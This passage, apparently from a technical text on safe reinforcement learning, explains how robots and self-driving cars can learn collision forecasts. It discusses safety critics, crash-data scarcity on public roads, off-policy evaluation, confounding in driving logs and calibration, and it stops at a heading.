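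The critic and the recovery policy start training on a set of recorded failures. For the navigation tasks, the researchers made the recordings by placing the robot in various positions and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. They kept these recordings for the rest of training and added the robot's new experience to them.

The critic and the task policy need different records of the same event. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward, but the recovery policy turns the vehicle away. The critic learns from the action the vehicle actually took, because otherwise it would rate driving forward as safe. The task policy learns as if its own proposal had caused the turn, so that it can learn that the proposal doesn't bring it closer to its goal. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

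Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method during training by (successes + 1) / (violations + 1), where a violation is usually a collision. For example, 99 successes and 9 violations give a score of 10. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in a comparison that included SQRL. It generally succeeded about as often as the others, with fewer violations.

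Recovery RL was also tested on a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the obstacles around it. It scored about three times higher than the next best method, though each method had only three training runs.

These scores leave out the deliberate violations in the initial data, so they do not measure the total number of violations involved in learning to be safe. The comparison between methods with a critic is still fair, because they all received the same data. Pre-training was essential to Recovery RL's performance, while updating the critic and the recovery policy during the task mattered much less. In an object-lifting task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance, although the main experiment used 20,000.

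In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had therefore usually detected the danger, but the warning came too late or the recovery policy could not escape. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a robot could instead use the warning to ask a human for help.

### Remembering crashes

Training a neural network on new, safe experience can also change its forecasts for dangerous situations the agent no longer encounters. This problem does not arise when each state has its own weight.

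Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a program with deep Q-learning on simple control problems. For as long as training continued, the program kept learning to avoid a catastrophe, forgetting about it and then repeating it. They gave the example of a hypothetical self-driving car that had to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember to avoid them.

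Many learning programs keep only recent experience, so they eventually lose their records of old crashes. Keeping everything helps only partly, because crashes can become a tiny share of the data. Suppose a robot has 100 crashes in its first 10,000 steps and none in the next 990,000. If it trains on random batches of 32 steps, only about one batch in 300 will contain a crash.

Lipton and colleagues kept the states shortly before each catastrophe in a separate "danger memory" that is never cleared. A second network, the fear model, learns to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Half of its training examples always come from the danger memory. The program then subtracts a penalty, λ × F(s′), from the value it is learning for an action, where F(s′) is the predicted danger in the next state and λ is its weight.

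The penalty discourages risky actions without ruling them out, so a large enough reward can still outweigh the danger. It can also discourage useful actions, but Lipton and colleagues proved that an accurate fear model reduces the average reward by at most λε if rewards are between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε. For example, if λ is 0.5 and ε is 2%, the reduction is at most 0.01.

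With the fear model, the program avoided catastrophes indefinitely on the toy problems. In the video game *Asteroids*, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, it lost fewer lives and scored higher. But the model has to predict danger early enough for the program to avoid it. When the model covered only the last few steps before a catastrophe, it predicted danger mostly in states where the catastrophe was already unavoidable.

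Srinivasan and colleagues found that keeping old data can also make a critic too cautious. Early in training, a robot may make a safe move and then crash because of an unsafe one. A critic trained on this sequence will rate the safe move as dangerous, even after the robot has stopped making unsafe ones. SQRL therefore trains its critic on a small set of recent runs, in which the critic already restricts the robot's actions.

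These findings are compatible because the harm from old data depends on how the learner uses it. A record that driving forward from state 8 caused a crash stays correct as long as the wall is there, but a record that the vehicle crashed two steps after leaving state 7 also depends on the policy it followed at the time. Recovery RL can safely keep its old crashes because it stores individual steps and fills in the next action from the current policy. Lipton and colleagues' danger labels lack this protection, so their fear model may keep penalising states that the current policy could handle.

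### Underestimated risks

Even with a good memory, a policy that picks the action with the lowest predicted risk will tend to pick actions whose risk the critic underestimates, just as a planner that searches many command sequences does. Suppose ten routes each have a true crash risk of 10%, and the robot has tried each one 20 times. There is a 73% chance that at least one route has had no crashes. A robot that chooses the route with the lowest estimated risk will therefore usually pick one with no recorded crashes and keep using it until it crashes.

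One remedy is to act on a pessimistic estimate of the collision risk. After 20 tries without a crash, a risk of up to about 14% is plausible at the 95% confidence level. After 200, the limit falls to about 1.5%. Choosing the route with the lowest upper limit favours routes with a long safe record over those that may have avoided a crash by luck in a few tries.

Such a limit is harder to compute for a neural network. Conservative Safety Critics, a method related to SQRL, instead trains the critic to overestimate risk. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) points out that this training objective makes the critic overestimate risk on average, but not necessarily in every state. A policy that searches for low risk estimates could still find a state where the critic underestimates the risk.

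Pessimism also prevents the robot from correcting some of its errors, because the robot avoids places that are actually safe. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the policy could be overly cautious in the cube task. A designer can let the robot occasionally test the places it avoids, but each test risks a collision.

Critics based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, estimate a safety margin instead of a probability. The margin is the smallest distance to an obstacle that the vehicle would reach if it did its best from now on. In a predictable environment it satisfies

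V(s) = min{d(s), max V(s′)}

where d(s) is the current distance to the obstacle, negative if the vehicle is inside it, and the maximum is over the available actions. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 12 metres away, the margin is 2 metres. If it is 8 metres away, the margin is −2 metres, and the car can no longer avoid the obstacle by braking.

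The boundary between safe and unsafe is therefore always at zero, whereas SQRL needs a suitable risk threshold. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* compared the two methods on a simple system controlled by its acceleration. SQRL's critic identified most safe states correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

Distances also give the learner information when the vehicle stops short of the obstacle, so it loses less information as collisions become rare. But this requires a sensor that measures distance, and the critic still has to learn what the vehicle can do at high speed. The maximum in the equation also brings back the problem of the ten routes, because it favors actions with overestimated margins.

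## Cars on public roads

Cars crash so rarely that recording 100 crashes takes millions of miles of driving, whereas a small robot in a pen can record that many in an afternoon. Developers also can't crash cars on purpose to collect the data faster.

### How many miles 100 crashes take

NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US government's road safety agency, estimates 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles of driving, or 1.88 crashes per million miles. The rate for a single vehicle is higher because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. The National Safety Council cites an NHTSA estimate that these crashes involved 10.9 million vehicles, or 3.3 vehicles per million miles.

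Estimating a small crash probability to within 10% takes about 100 crashes, and one car would have to drive about 30 million miles to have that many. According to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, Americans drove 3.25 trillion miles that year in 306 million registered vehicles, or about 10,600 miles per vehicle. At that rate, one car would need about 2,800 years to drive 30 million miles.

The result depends heavily on which crashes we count. The table gives crash rates for one human-driven vehicle. The serious-injury rate is a benchmark from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and covers the city streets where its cars operate. The other rates are national.

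| Event | Per million miles | Miles for 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash, including unreported ones | 7.1 | 14 million |
| Police-reported crash | 3.3 | 30 million |
| Police-reported crash with a non-fatal injury | 0.93 | 107 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 476 million |
| Fatal crash | 0.017 | 5.9 billion |

Counting minor contacts further shortens the distance needed to record 100 crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes an estimate that human ride-hail drivers have one crash per 15,414 miles, or 100 in about 1.5 million miles. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, the estimate is one per 85,027 miles, or 100 in about 8.5 million. The paper criticises some of the assumptions behind these figures, and a forecast of minor contacts would be of little use for predicting serious crashes.

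The safer a car is, the more miles it takes to measure how often it crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) concluded that 6.1 million miles were too few to tell how often severe collisions happen. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three. Those miles are enough to show a large difference from human drivers, but at this rate the cars would have to drive about nine billion miles to have 100 such crashes.

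About every nine minutes, 100 police-reported crashes happen on US roads. These crashes happen anyway, so learning from recordings of them would not cause any more. This may be the best argument for off-policy learning in cars, with human driving as the behaviour policy.

Forecasting a type of crash requires data on crashes of that type. Waymo's benchmark predicts that human drivers would have about 93 crashes with injured pedestrians over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. At that rate, they would need to drive about 290 million miles to have 100 such crashes, which would be spread over many different streets and speeds.

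### Forecasting whether the road ahead will stay clear

One way to avoid needing crashes is to forecast something more common. Graves, Rezaee and Scheideman (2020), in *Perception as prediction using general value functions in autonomous driving applications*, forecast whether a safety zone in front of a car would stay clear. Their cumulant is 1 when the zone is clear and 0 when something is inside it. The length of the zone is

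h = d + vτ

where v is the car's speed, d is a minimum distance and τ is a time gap. In their simulated driving tests, d was 4 metres and τ was 3 seconds, so the zone was 87 metres long at 100 kilometres per hour. They trained a similar forecast for the vehicle behind, which could warn the driver if it was approaching too fast.

Graves and colleagues multiplied the cumulant by 1 − γ to keep the forecast between 0 and 1. If the zone stays clear for k steps and then remains blocked, the forecast is 1 − γ^k. Their discounts of 0.95 and 0.983 correspond to horizons of about one and three seconds, which implies about 20 steps per second. One second before the zone becomes blocked, the forecast is 0.64 with the shorter horizon and 0.29 with the longer one. The longer horizon therefore gives an earlier warning, but they found it harder to learn.

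The target policy was "keep doing what I'm doing", which meant drawing each action from a narrow range around the previous one. The behaviour policy did the same, except that it occasionally chose an action completely at random. The network received the next action as an input, and the learner drew the action after that from the target policy. As with the safety critics described earlier, this removes the need for importance sampling ratios.

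Graves and colleagues trained the forecasts in a racing simulator with other vehicles on the road, then used them for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. In one test, the car approached a stopped vehicle at 100 kilometres per hour. In another, it followed a car that was travelling at 80 kilometres per hour and then stopped abruptly. Two controllers that used the forecasts performed about as well as a conventional cruise controller with collision avoidance and kept the safety zone clear in most experiments.

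One of the controllers compared 21 possible actions at each step. A planner that simulated sequences of five actions needed about 3,000 predictions per step to perform similarly. Forecasting the results of a fixed driving policy can therefore take much less computation, although a planner can evaluate manoeuvres that the policy leaves out.

The researchers also trained forecasts in other simulators and used them on real vehicles. A Jackal, a small wheeled robot, stopped without a collision when following a walking person, when approaching a stationary obstacle and when someone stepped in front of it. A full-size test vehicle on a closed course braked for real and virtual objects, and later stopped for pedestrians and other vehicles on a circular road.

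These are small demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report the number of trials or the failure rate for the real vehicles. They are also little evidence of the benefits of off-policy learning, because the behaviour policy was so close to the target policy that the researchers noticed no appreciable difference between learning on-policy and off-policy.

### Steering a robot with off-policy forecasts

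In *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020) used data from a real Jackal robot to train forecasts of its position in the lane and its angle to the road, rather than collisions. The target policy again kept the steering and speed close to their last values.

The target policy keeps steering as the robot is steering now. This is bad driving, but a forecast of what would happen shows where the road bends. A perfect driver always stays in the centre of the lane, so a forecast of that driver's distance from the centre would be zero on every road and would not reveal the bends.

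The researchers marked out nine closed tracks with tape on carpet and used six for training. The robot drove around these for 40 hours and recorded about 1.5 million images. A controller varied its path randomly but kept it near the road, which made the exploration fairly safe. A laser scanner and a map supplied the robot's position for training, while the finished system used only the camera, the current speed and the last action.

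All the learning was offline. The researchers first trained eight forecasts over different horizons for five million updates. They then trained a driving policy for another five million, with the forecasts as inputs. For comparison, they trained another policy directly on the images, with the same data and total number of updates.

They tested both on a new rectangular track at a target speed of 0.4 metres per second. The table includes a score for how often the robot came close to leaving its lane; a lower score is better.

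| Policy | Direction | Average speed | Near-exit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| With forecasts | Counterclockwise | 0.32 m/s | 0 |
| Directly from images | Counterclockwise | 0.18 m/s | 0.04 |
| With forecasts | Clockwise | 0.31 m/s | 0 |
| Directly from images | Clockwise | 0.17 m/s | 0.54 |

The policy with forecasts also did better than a conventional controller that used the laser scanner and a map. Across the three test tracks, the conventional controller's near-exit scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.39, compared with 0 to 0.01 for the policy with forecasts. But the conventional controller was hard to tune at this speed, and the gap was smaller at 0.25 metres per second. Damaging the lane markings raised the scores of the policy with forecasts to 0.07 on the oval track and 0.09 on the most complex one.

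This is better evidence that off-policy forecasts can help a real machine drive, but it comes from one slow robot on indoor tracks with no traffic. In simulation, three of the six test tracks were not completed by any of the learned policies.

### Estimating what a driver might have done

Recordings of human drivers don't include the action probabilities that importance sampling requires. Graves and colleagues estimated these probabilities in the lane-keeping study by training a network to distinguish recorded actions from random ones.

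The network sees equal numbers of both. Let g be the probability it gives that an action in a certain situation came from the recording, and let u be the probability of that action in the random data. The behaviour policy's probability is then approximately

b = u × g / (1 − g)

Suppose a driver can either continue or turn away, and each action makes up half of the random data. If the driver continues 10% of the time, a perfect network outputs g = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.167 for continuing. The formula converts this to 0.5 × 0.167/0.833 = 0.1, the correct probability. For a target policy that always continues, the ratio is 1/0.1 = 10.

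The estimate is least reliable where drivers are most careful. If the driver continues only 1% of the time, the correct g is about 0.02 and the ratio is 100. If the network outputs 0.01 instead, this small error raises the estimated ratio to about 200 and doubles the weight of any crash that follows.

Graves and colleagues sampled recorded steps for training with probability proportional to their ratios, instead of multiplying each update by its ratio. A step with a ratio of 10 is used ten times as often as one with a ratio of 1. This reduces the variance of the updates, at least for linear forecasts, but does not correct errors in the ratios. Like ordinary importance sampling, it also does not correct the mix of situations in the data.

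In this work, the researchers did not test the method under difficult conditions. They collected the robot's data with their own random controller, and in simulation they chose exploration settings that kept the behaviour policy close to the target policy. Human drivers approaching an obstacle behave much less like the target policy of "keep going".

Networks that take the action as an input avoid the ratios, but they still need examples of drivers continuing.

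### Using close calls instead of crashes

Close calls are much more common than crashes. A common measure of how close they are is the time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by how fast it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The safety zone that Graves and colleagues used is a similar signal, but its length depends on the car's own speed, not on how fast the gap is closing.

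If one close call in 1,000 leads to a police-reported crash, a car would have 100 close calls in about 30,000 miles but would take 30 million miles to have 100 crashes. Close calls are therefore an efficient way to learn which situations bring vehicles close together.

Close calls are a worse guide to crashes if some are more likely than others to end in one. For example, a busy junction might have 1,000 close calls a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a crash because drivers expect them. A quieter junction where a hedge blocks the view might have only 100 a year, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The quieter junction would then have ten times as many crashes on average.

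The link between close calls and crashes may also change when a computer drives. Waymo's benchmark predicts that human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes at intersections and 169 front-to-rear injury crashes over the distance its cars have driven. Waymo's cars had 15 and 88. These counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault, so we can't infer from them what Waymo's cars did wrong. But the reduction was much larger for intersection crashes than for front-to-rear ones, so it would be risky to assume that an automated car has as many crashes per close call as human drivers do.

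One remedy is to estimate a separate conversion rate for each type of situation, but this again requires data on crashes of each type. Another is to measure how near each close call came to a collision and extrapolate to actual collisions. That works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded close calls. If many crashes happen because a driver never looked up, while most close calls involve drivers who braked in time, the extrapolation can be badly wrong.

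A forecast that uses close calls, like one that uses crashes, is off-policy only if it is about a different way of driving from the one in the recordings.

### Learning offline from recorded driving

A company with many cars on the road can record far more driving than a research group with one robot. Offline reinforcement learning on these recordings is off-policy in the strict sense, while training a network to copy the drivers is only imitation.

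The lane-keeping robot's driving policy is a small-scale example. It used batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), in which one network proposes actions similar to those in the recordings, a second adjusts them slightly, and a third estimates their long-term value. Staying close to the recorded actions keeps the policy from choosing ones whose value the third network might overestimate for lack of data.

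Excluding actions that are rare in the data is a sensible way to learn safe driving. But careful drivers rarely keep going towards danger, so BCQ would tend to exclude those actions, even though a collision forecast has to cover them.

Suppose drivers approaching a stopped queue brake in 99,999 of 100,000 cases and continue in the other one. An importance sampling learner would give that one case a weight of 100,000, so its forecast would depend almost entirely on it.

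A larger fleet can provide more such cases. A million cars that each drove as much as the average US vehicle would cover 476 million miles in about 16 days. If the human-driver benchmark for Waymo's cities applied, we would expect human drivers to have about 100 crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance. Collecting this data would not have to make driving any more dangerous.

Drivers who keep going are not a random sample. They may be distracted or driving in fog, and either could also affect whether they crash. If the recordings don't show these causes, a learner may attribute the outcome to continuing.

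Some of these forecasts don't need recorded crashes. If a car continues at full speed towards a concrete barrier, we can calculate when they will collide. Recordings are more useful when the outcome depends on other people, such as when the car in front may move away. This is similar to the example of the wall where driving on causes a crash only 10% of the time.

### Simulated crashes

Developers can also produce the missing crashes in a simulator. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, trained a policy to brake and steer in the last moments before a collision. Each simulated scenario put the car on course to hit a pedestrian or another vehicle within 0.25 to 1.5 seconds, at 1 to 30 metres per second.

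They trained two versions. The first received the same penalty for every person involved in a collision, while the second received a penalty based on the estimated risk of serious harm. For pedestrians, the second used the formula

Risk of death = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

where v is the impact speed in kilometres per hour. This gives a risk of 1.5% at 30 kilometres per hour and 57% at 80. Both versions did better than braking in a straight line, and the second did best. The collision rate fell by up to 60%.

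Their learning algorithm, DDPG, is off-policy in the strict sense because it learns from stored experience that earlier versions of the policy produced. Reusing this experience reduces the amount of simulated driving needed. Training in a simulator avoids real crashes, and it would do so for an on-policy algorithm too.

Rana and Malhi (2021), in *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge*, made simulated traffic more dangerous by adding vehicles and making other drivers accelerate and steer unpredictably. They used a form of deep Q-learning, an off-policy method, to train one set of policies in this traffic and another in normal traffic, on five tasks including roundabouts and lane changes. When they tested both sets in both kinds of traffic, the policies trained with risky drivers earned more reward, and their advantage grew as traffic became denser.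 Because they measured reward, the result does not directly show how many collisions the training prevented.

Training in unusually dangerous simulated traffic can improve a driving policy, but a collision predictor trained on that traffic will overestimate the risk on normal roads. To correct this, we have to reweight the simulated events to match how often they happen on normal roads.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one of every 10,000 approaches to a crossing, and a car that keeps going hits the pedestrian 10% of the time. The natural crash rate is one in 100,000, so it would take about ten million approaches to see 100 crashes. If the simulator makes the pedestrian step out half the time, about 2,000 simulated approaches are enough. Each approach in which the pedestrian steps out then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, which brings the estimated crash rate back to one in 100,000.

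This weight has the same form as an importance sampling ratio, but it corrects for a change in the pedestrian's behaviour instead of the car's. Frank and colleagues used the same correction for simulated network failures. The car can follow the target policy throughout, which makes the forecast on-policy with respect to the car.

The calculation also shows that the simulator still needs real data on how often pedestrians step out. Observing 100 such events would take about a million real approaches, though none has to end in a crash, because drivers can brake. The 10% then has to come from the simulator's model of how cars and pedestrians move. If the true figure is 20%, the forecast will be half of what it should be, however many crashes we simulate.

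In self-play, copies of a driving policy share a simulated road and learn from interacting. They can crash as often as training requires. Whether self-play is off-policy depends on the algorithm. The copies may develop habits that human drivers don't share, so their crash rate doesn't reliably predict the rate in real traffic. Learned world models can also generate new scenes, but they have the weakness described earlier if their training data contain few crashes.

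### When other road users react

A recording of traffic shows how other road users responded to what the car actually did. If we change the car's behaviour but replay everyone else's movements unchanged, the result can be wrong.

Suppose that in 1,000 recordings a car slows down and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. We want to know what would have happened if the car had kept its speed. If we replay the pedestrians' recorded movements unchanged, the car might hit all 1,000. But if 95% of them would have waited when they saw that the car was not slowing down, the correct number is 50, and the replay overstates the risk by a factor of 20.

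Porav and Newman assumed that other road users could not brake or change direction to avoid the collision. This is probably nearly true over the last half second, but over several seconds people have time to react, so the assumption would make many manoeuvres look more dangerous than they are.

A forecast learned from real encounters doesn't need a separate model of these reactions. If pedestrians usually wait when a car keeps going, the data will contain few collisions after that action and the forecast will be low. Graves and colleagues considered this a main advantage of the safety-zone forecasts, which can learn from the movements of the car ahead whether it is likely to brake. However, they simulated the other drivers in their experiments. They proposed learning off-policy from real driving next, because realistic drivers are hard to program.

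Such data can still become outdated when people change how they respond to a car. Pedestrians who have learned that driverless taxis always stop may step out in front of one more readily than in front of a car driven by a person. A forecast based on encounters with human drivers would then underestimate the chance of a collision if a taxi didn't stop.

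## Checking a collision forecast without crashing

A forecast of what would happen if a vehicle drove on can't be checked against what happens when it turns away. If the forecast is 0.9 and the vehicle turns, the absence of a crash doesn't show whether the forecast was right. The direct test is to drive on and see whether the vehicle crashes, as the Kobuki did in its 4,500 test drives. Rafiee and colleagues point out that this gets harder when a robot learns thousands of forecasts about policies it never follows. They suggest that researchers could instead evaluate learned policies using data the robot already has.

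### What a series of safe trials can establish

Suppose a vehicle continues driving in n independent trials and never crashes. If the true risk of a crash in each trial is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons whose patients had not yet had a particular complication. The rule works well when n is above 30.

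If 300 trials all end without a crash, the risk per trial is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 crash-free trials. If one of n trials ends in a crash, the upper bound on the risk rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The trials also have to resemble the situations we care about. If we drive at one wall 300 times on a dry afternoon, we learn little about a wet floor or a different wall.

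Only trials in which the vehicle drove on count towards n. If a log contains 100,000 approaches to stopped queues with no crashes, but the drivers braked in all but ten, then n is only 10 and the risk of driving on could be as high as 26%.

### Reweighting logged outcomes

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from data gathered by another policy. The basic method, described earlier, reweights complete outcomes. When a coin-tossing vehicle's approach matches the target policy "always drive forward", the approach's weight doubles with every step.

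| Steps | Weight of a matching approach | Approaches needed for 100 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 102,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 105 million |

The Kobuki takes ten steps per second, so 20 steps is only two seconds of driving. A log of 1,000 approaches would have a 99.9% chance of containing no match, in which case the estimated crash risk would be zero regardless of what the wall was like. If one approach did match and ended in a crash, the estimated risk would be about 1,049, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

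Weighting each signal only by the ratios up to that point can reduce the variance. This doesn't help with a crash at the end of an approach, because the crash is still weighted by the product of all the ratios.

### Escaping the exponential growth

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, reweight visits to states instead of whole paths. The weight of an outcome after action a in state s is

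[d_π(s) / d_b(s)] × [π(a) / b(a)]

where d_π(s) and d_b(s) are how often the target and behaviour policies visit the state. They give the example of states arranged in a circle, where one policy mostly moves clockwise and the other mostly anticlockwise. Their paths differ greatly, but both policies visit every state equally often. The first ratio is therefore 1, and the weight does not grow with the length of the path.

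This method has no advantage in the corridor of the Collision task, because there is only one way to reach the wall and counting visits is the same as counting paths. The target policy reaches state 8 eight times as often as the coin-tossing vehicle, and driving forward from there has a ratio of 2, so a crash still has a weight of 16. If half of all vehicles joined the corridor directly in its last state, a crash would have a weight of at most 4, however long the corridor was.

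The method also has to learn the visiting ratios from data, which requires a behaviour policy that visits every relevant state, a sufficiently flexible class of functions, and a state description that includes everything that affects what happens next. Even then, it may not help over short periods, because neither this kind of weighting nor the step-by-step kind always reduces the variance when the horizon is finite (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*).

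The requirement on the state description is the hardest to meet on a real vehicle. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, explain that if the sensors don't reveal the full state, one can treat the entire history of observations and actions as the state. Each history is then a separate path, and the exponential growth returns. They prove that fitting a model of the environment avoids this in some settings, for example when each observation gives enough information about the hidden state.

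*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) settles a case that earlier work left open. Its example closely resembles a collision forecast, because the target policy always continues while the behaviour policy often does something else.

An agent moves along two lanes that look identical. Continuing keeps it in its lane, and each of the other two actions always puts it in one particular lane, whichever lane it was in. The only unknown is which lane the agent enters if it continues on the first step. At the end, it has a 25% chance of a reward in one lane and a 75% chance in the other. Once the behaviour policy takes one of the other two actions, the rest of the run contains no information about the unknown.

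The behaviour policy takes each action with probability at least 1/6, so the data satisfy coverage. But the number of logged runs needed to identify the target policy's value with 90% reliability grows from 43 at a horizon of 4 to 143,982 at a horizon of 24. No estimator can manage with fewer, even if it knows everything else about the environment. Running the target policy itself would take seven runs at any horizon. With a sensor that showed the lane after the first step, four logged runs would be enough.

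This is a worst case, and Jajoo does not present it as typical of navigation. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) shows that the exponential growth is avoidable when the environment is smooth in a specific sense. That smoothness probably does not hold near a collision, since a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a crash.

### Bounds instead of single estimates

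An estimate with such high variance is of little use for a safety decision unless we also know how wrong it could be. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a lower bound on a policy's average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

They tested it on 100,000 simulated runs of 20 steps each. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that depends on the largest possible value, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000. Their own bound was 0.154, close to the estimated average of 0.191.

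The method caps the weighted returns, in this case at about 100. Capping cannot raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the original average. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound.

If the return is 1 for a crash, capping gives a lower bound on the crash risk, but safety requires an upper bound. We therefore have to set the return to 1 for a safe outcome, so that the lower bound on the chance of safety gives an upper bound on the crash risk.

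Suppose a log contains 1,600 approaches to the wall, where driving on causes a crash 10% of the time. The vehicle drives all the way in 100 of them and crashes in 10. With the best possible cap, the formula of Thomas and colleagues shows that the chance of safety is at least 56%, so the crash risk could be up to 44%. Counting the 10 crashes in the 100 matching approaches gives a tighter upper limit of about 16%. The count works here because all matching approaches have the same weight, but it would not work with unequal weights.

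*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) noted that tight bounds of this kind needed too much data for robotics. Approximate bounds need less. Jiang and Li calculated one for each candidate policy by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from the estimate, and kept the old policy if no candidate had a better bound. In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, they adopted good policies more readily with their estimator than with importance sampling. When they deliberately supplied bad candidates, their estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling with 5,000 runs.

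*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends off-policy evaluation as a check before deployment, partly because the data need to cover only the path of the policy being tested. This requirement is easy to meet when the new policy drives much like the old one, but hard to meet for "always drive forward", because its path leads through situations that careful drivers avoid.

### Causes missing from the log

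In Jajoo's example, neither the behaviour policy nor the learner can see the lane. Recordings of human driving have a different problem, because the driver may react to something the sensors missed.

Suppose a log records a car's speed and position but not pedestrians. In 1,000 approaches to a crossing, a pedestrian steps out 100 times. The driver brakes in 90 of these cases and still hits the pedestrian in 9. In the other 10, the driver continues and hits the pedestrian every time. When nobody steps out, the driver always continues without a collision.

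| Action | Approaches in the log | Collisions | Apparent risk | True risk if drivers always did this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 90 | 9 | 10% | 1% |
| Continue | 910 | 10 | 1.1% | 10% |

Braking appears about nine times as dangerous as continuing, but it is actually ten times safer. It looks more dangerous because drivers brake when someone is in the way and usually continue when the road is clear.

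Importance sampling does not correct this. Drivers in the log continue in 91% of approaches, so each of the 10 collisions gets a weight of 1.1, and the estimated risk of continuing stays at 1.1%. Weighting by the probability of continuing when a pedestrian steps out, which is 10%, would give each collision a weight of 10 and produce the right estimate, but we can't calculate that probability without a record of the pedestrian. A network that takes the action as an input makes the same error, and more data of the same kind would only make us more confident in the wrong estimate.

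*Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a driver brakes on an icy road but the sensors don't detect the ice. The sensors can also record a misleading substitute for the cause. In an example from *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), a program that copies human drivers learns to brake when the dashboard brake light is already on, instead of reacting to the hazard.

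The effect of an action generally can't be determined from such data without further assumptions or information (*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, 2026). For example, *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden cause affects the driver's choices, and uses it to calculate a range for the policy's value instead of a single number.

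The range may be too wide to use. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) found that evaluation over several decisions is almost always unreliable, even with such a limit. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) reports extremely conservative bounds when the hidden cause persists over time, as ice does. In our example, assuming that the driver reacts only weakly would also be implausible, because a pedestrian raises the chance of braking from 0 to 90%.

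It is better to avoid the problem when collecting the data, for example by choosing actions at random. An automated car's actions depend on the scene, but its developers can record every input its software uses. Its logs are therefore safer to learn from than recordings of human drivers, except where a human takes over.

### Calibration and missed collisions

A collision probability is calibrated if it matches how often crashes happen. For example, a tenth of the situations with a 10% forecast should end in a crash when the vehicle drives on. A discounted forecast should match the average discounted outcome instead.

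The comparison must use only cases where the vehicle followed the target policy, or reweight the others. A correct crash probability for state 5 of the corridor would look 16 times too high if it were compared with the coin-tossing vehicle's raw outcomes.

Average error is a poor measure when crashes are rare. Suppose we test four predictors on 10,000 situations, 10 of which end in a crash if the car drives on. We count a forecast above 5% as an alarm.

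| Forecast | Correct calls | Mean squared error | Crashes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 99.90% | 0.00100 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Always 0.1% | 99.90% | 0.00100 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 100% in 100 situations, 0 elsewhere | 99.08% | 0.00920 | 1 of 10 | 91 |
| 9% in the same 100 situations, 0.01% elsewhere | 99.08% | 0.00092 | 1 of 10 | 91 |

The predictors that always forecast 0 and always forecast 0.1% tie for the most correct calls, but both miss every crash. The last predictor catches nine of the ten crashes, but its mean squared error is only 8% lower than that of always forecasting 0.

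Calibration alone is not enough either. The second and fourth predictors are both calibrated, but the second can't distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones. The third can distinguish them, but it exaggerates the danger, so it has the highest error. A useful test should therefore report calibration, missed crashes and false alarms separately.

The number of crashes limits how precise such a test can be. A predictor that catches nine out of ten crashes could have a true detection rate as low as 61%. By the rule of three, a predictor that catches all of 100 crashes could still miss up to 3% of future crashes.

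### Testing in a simulator

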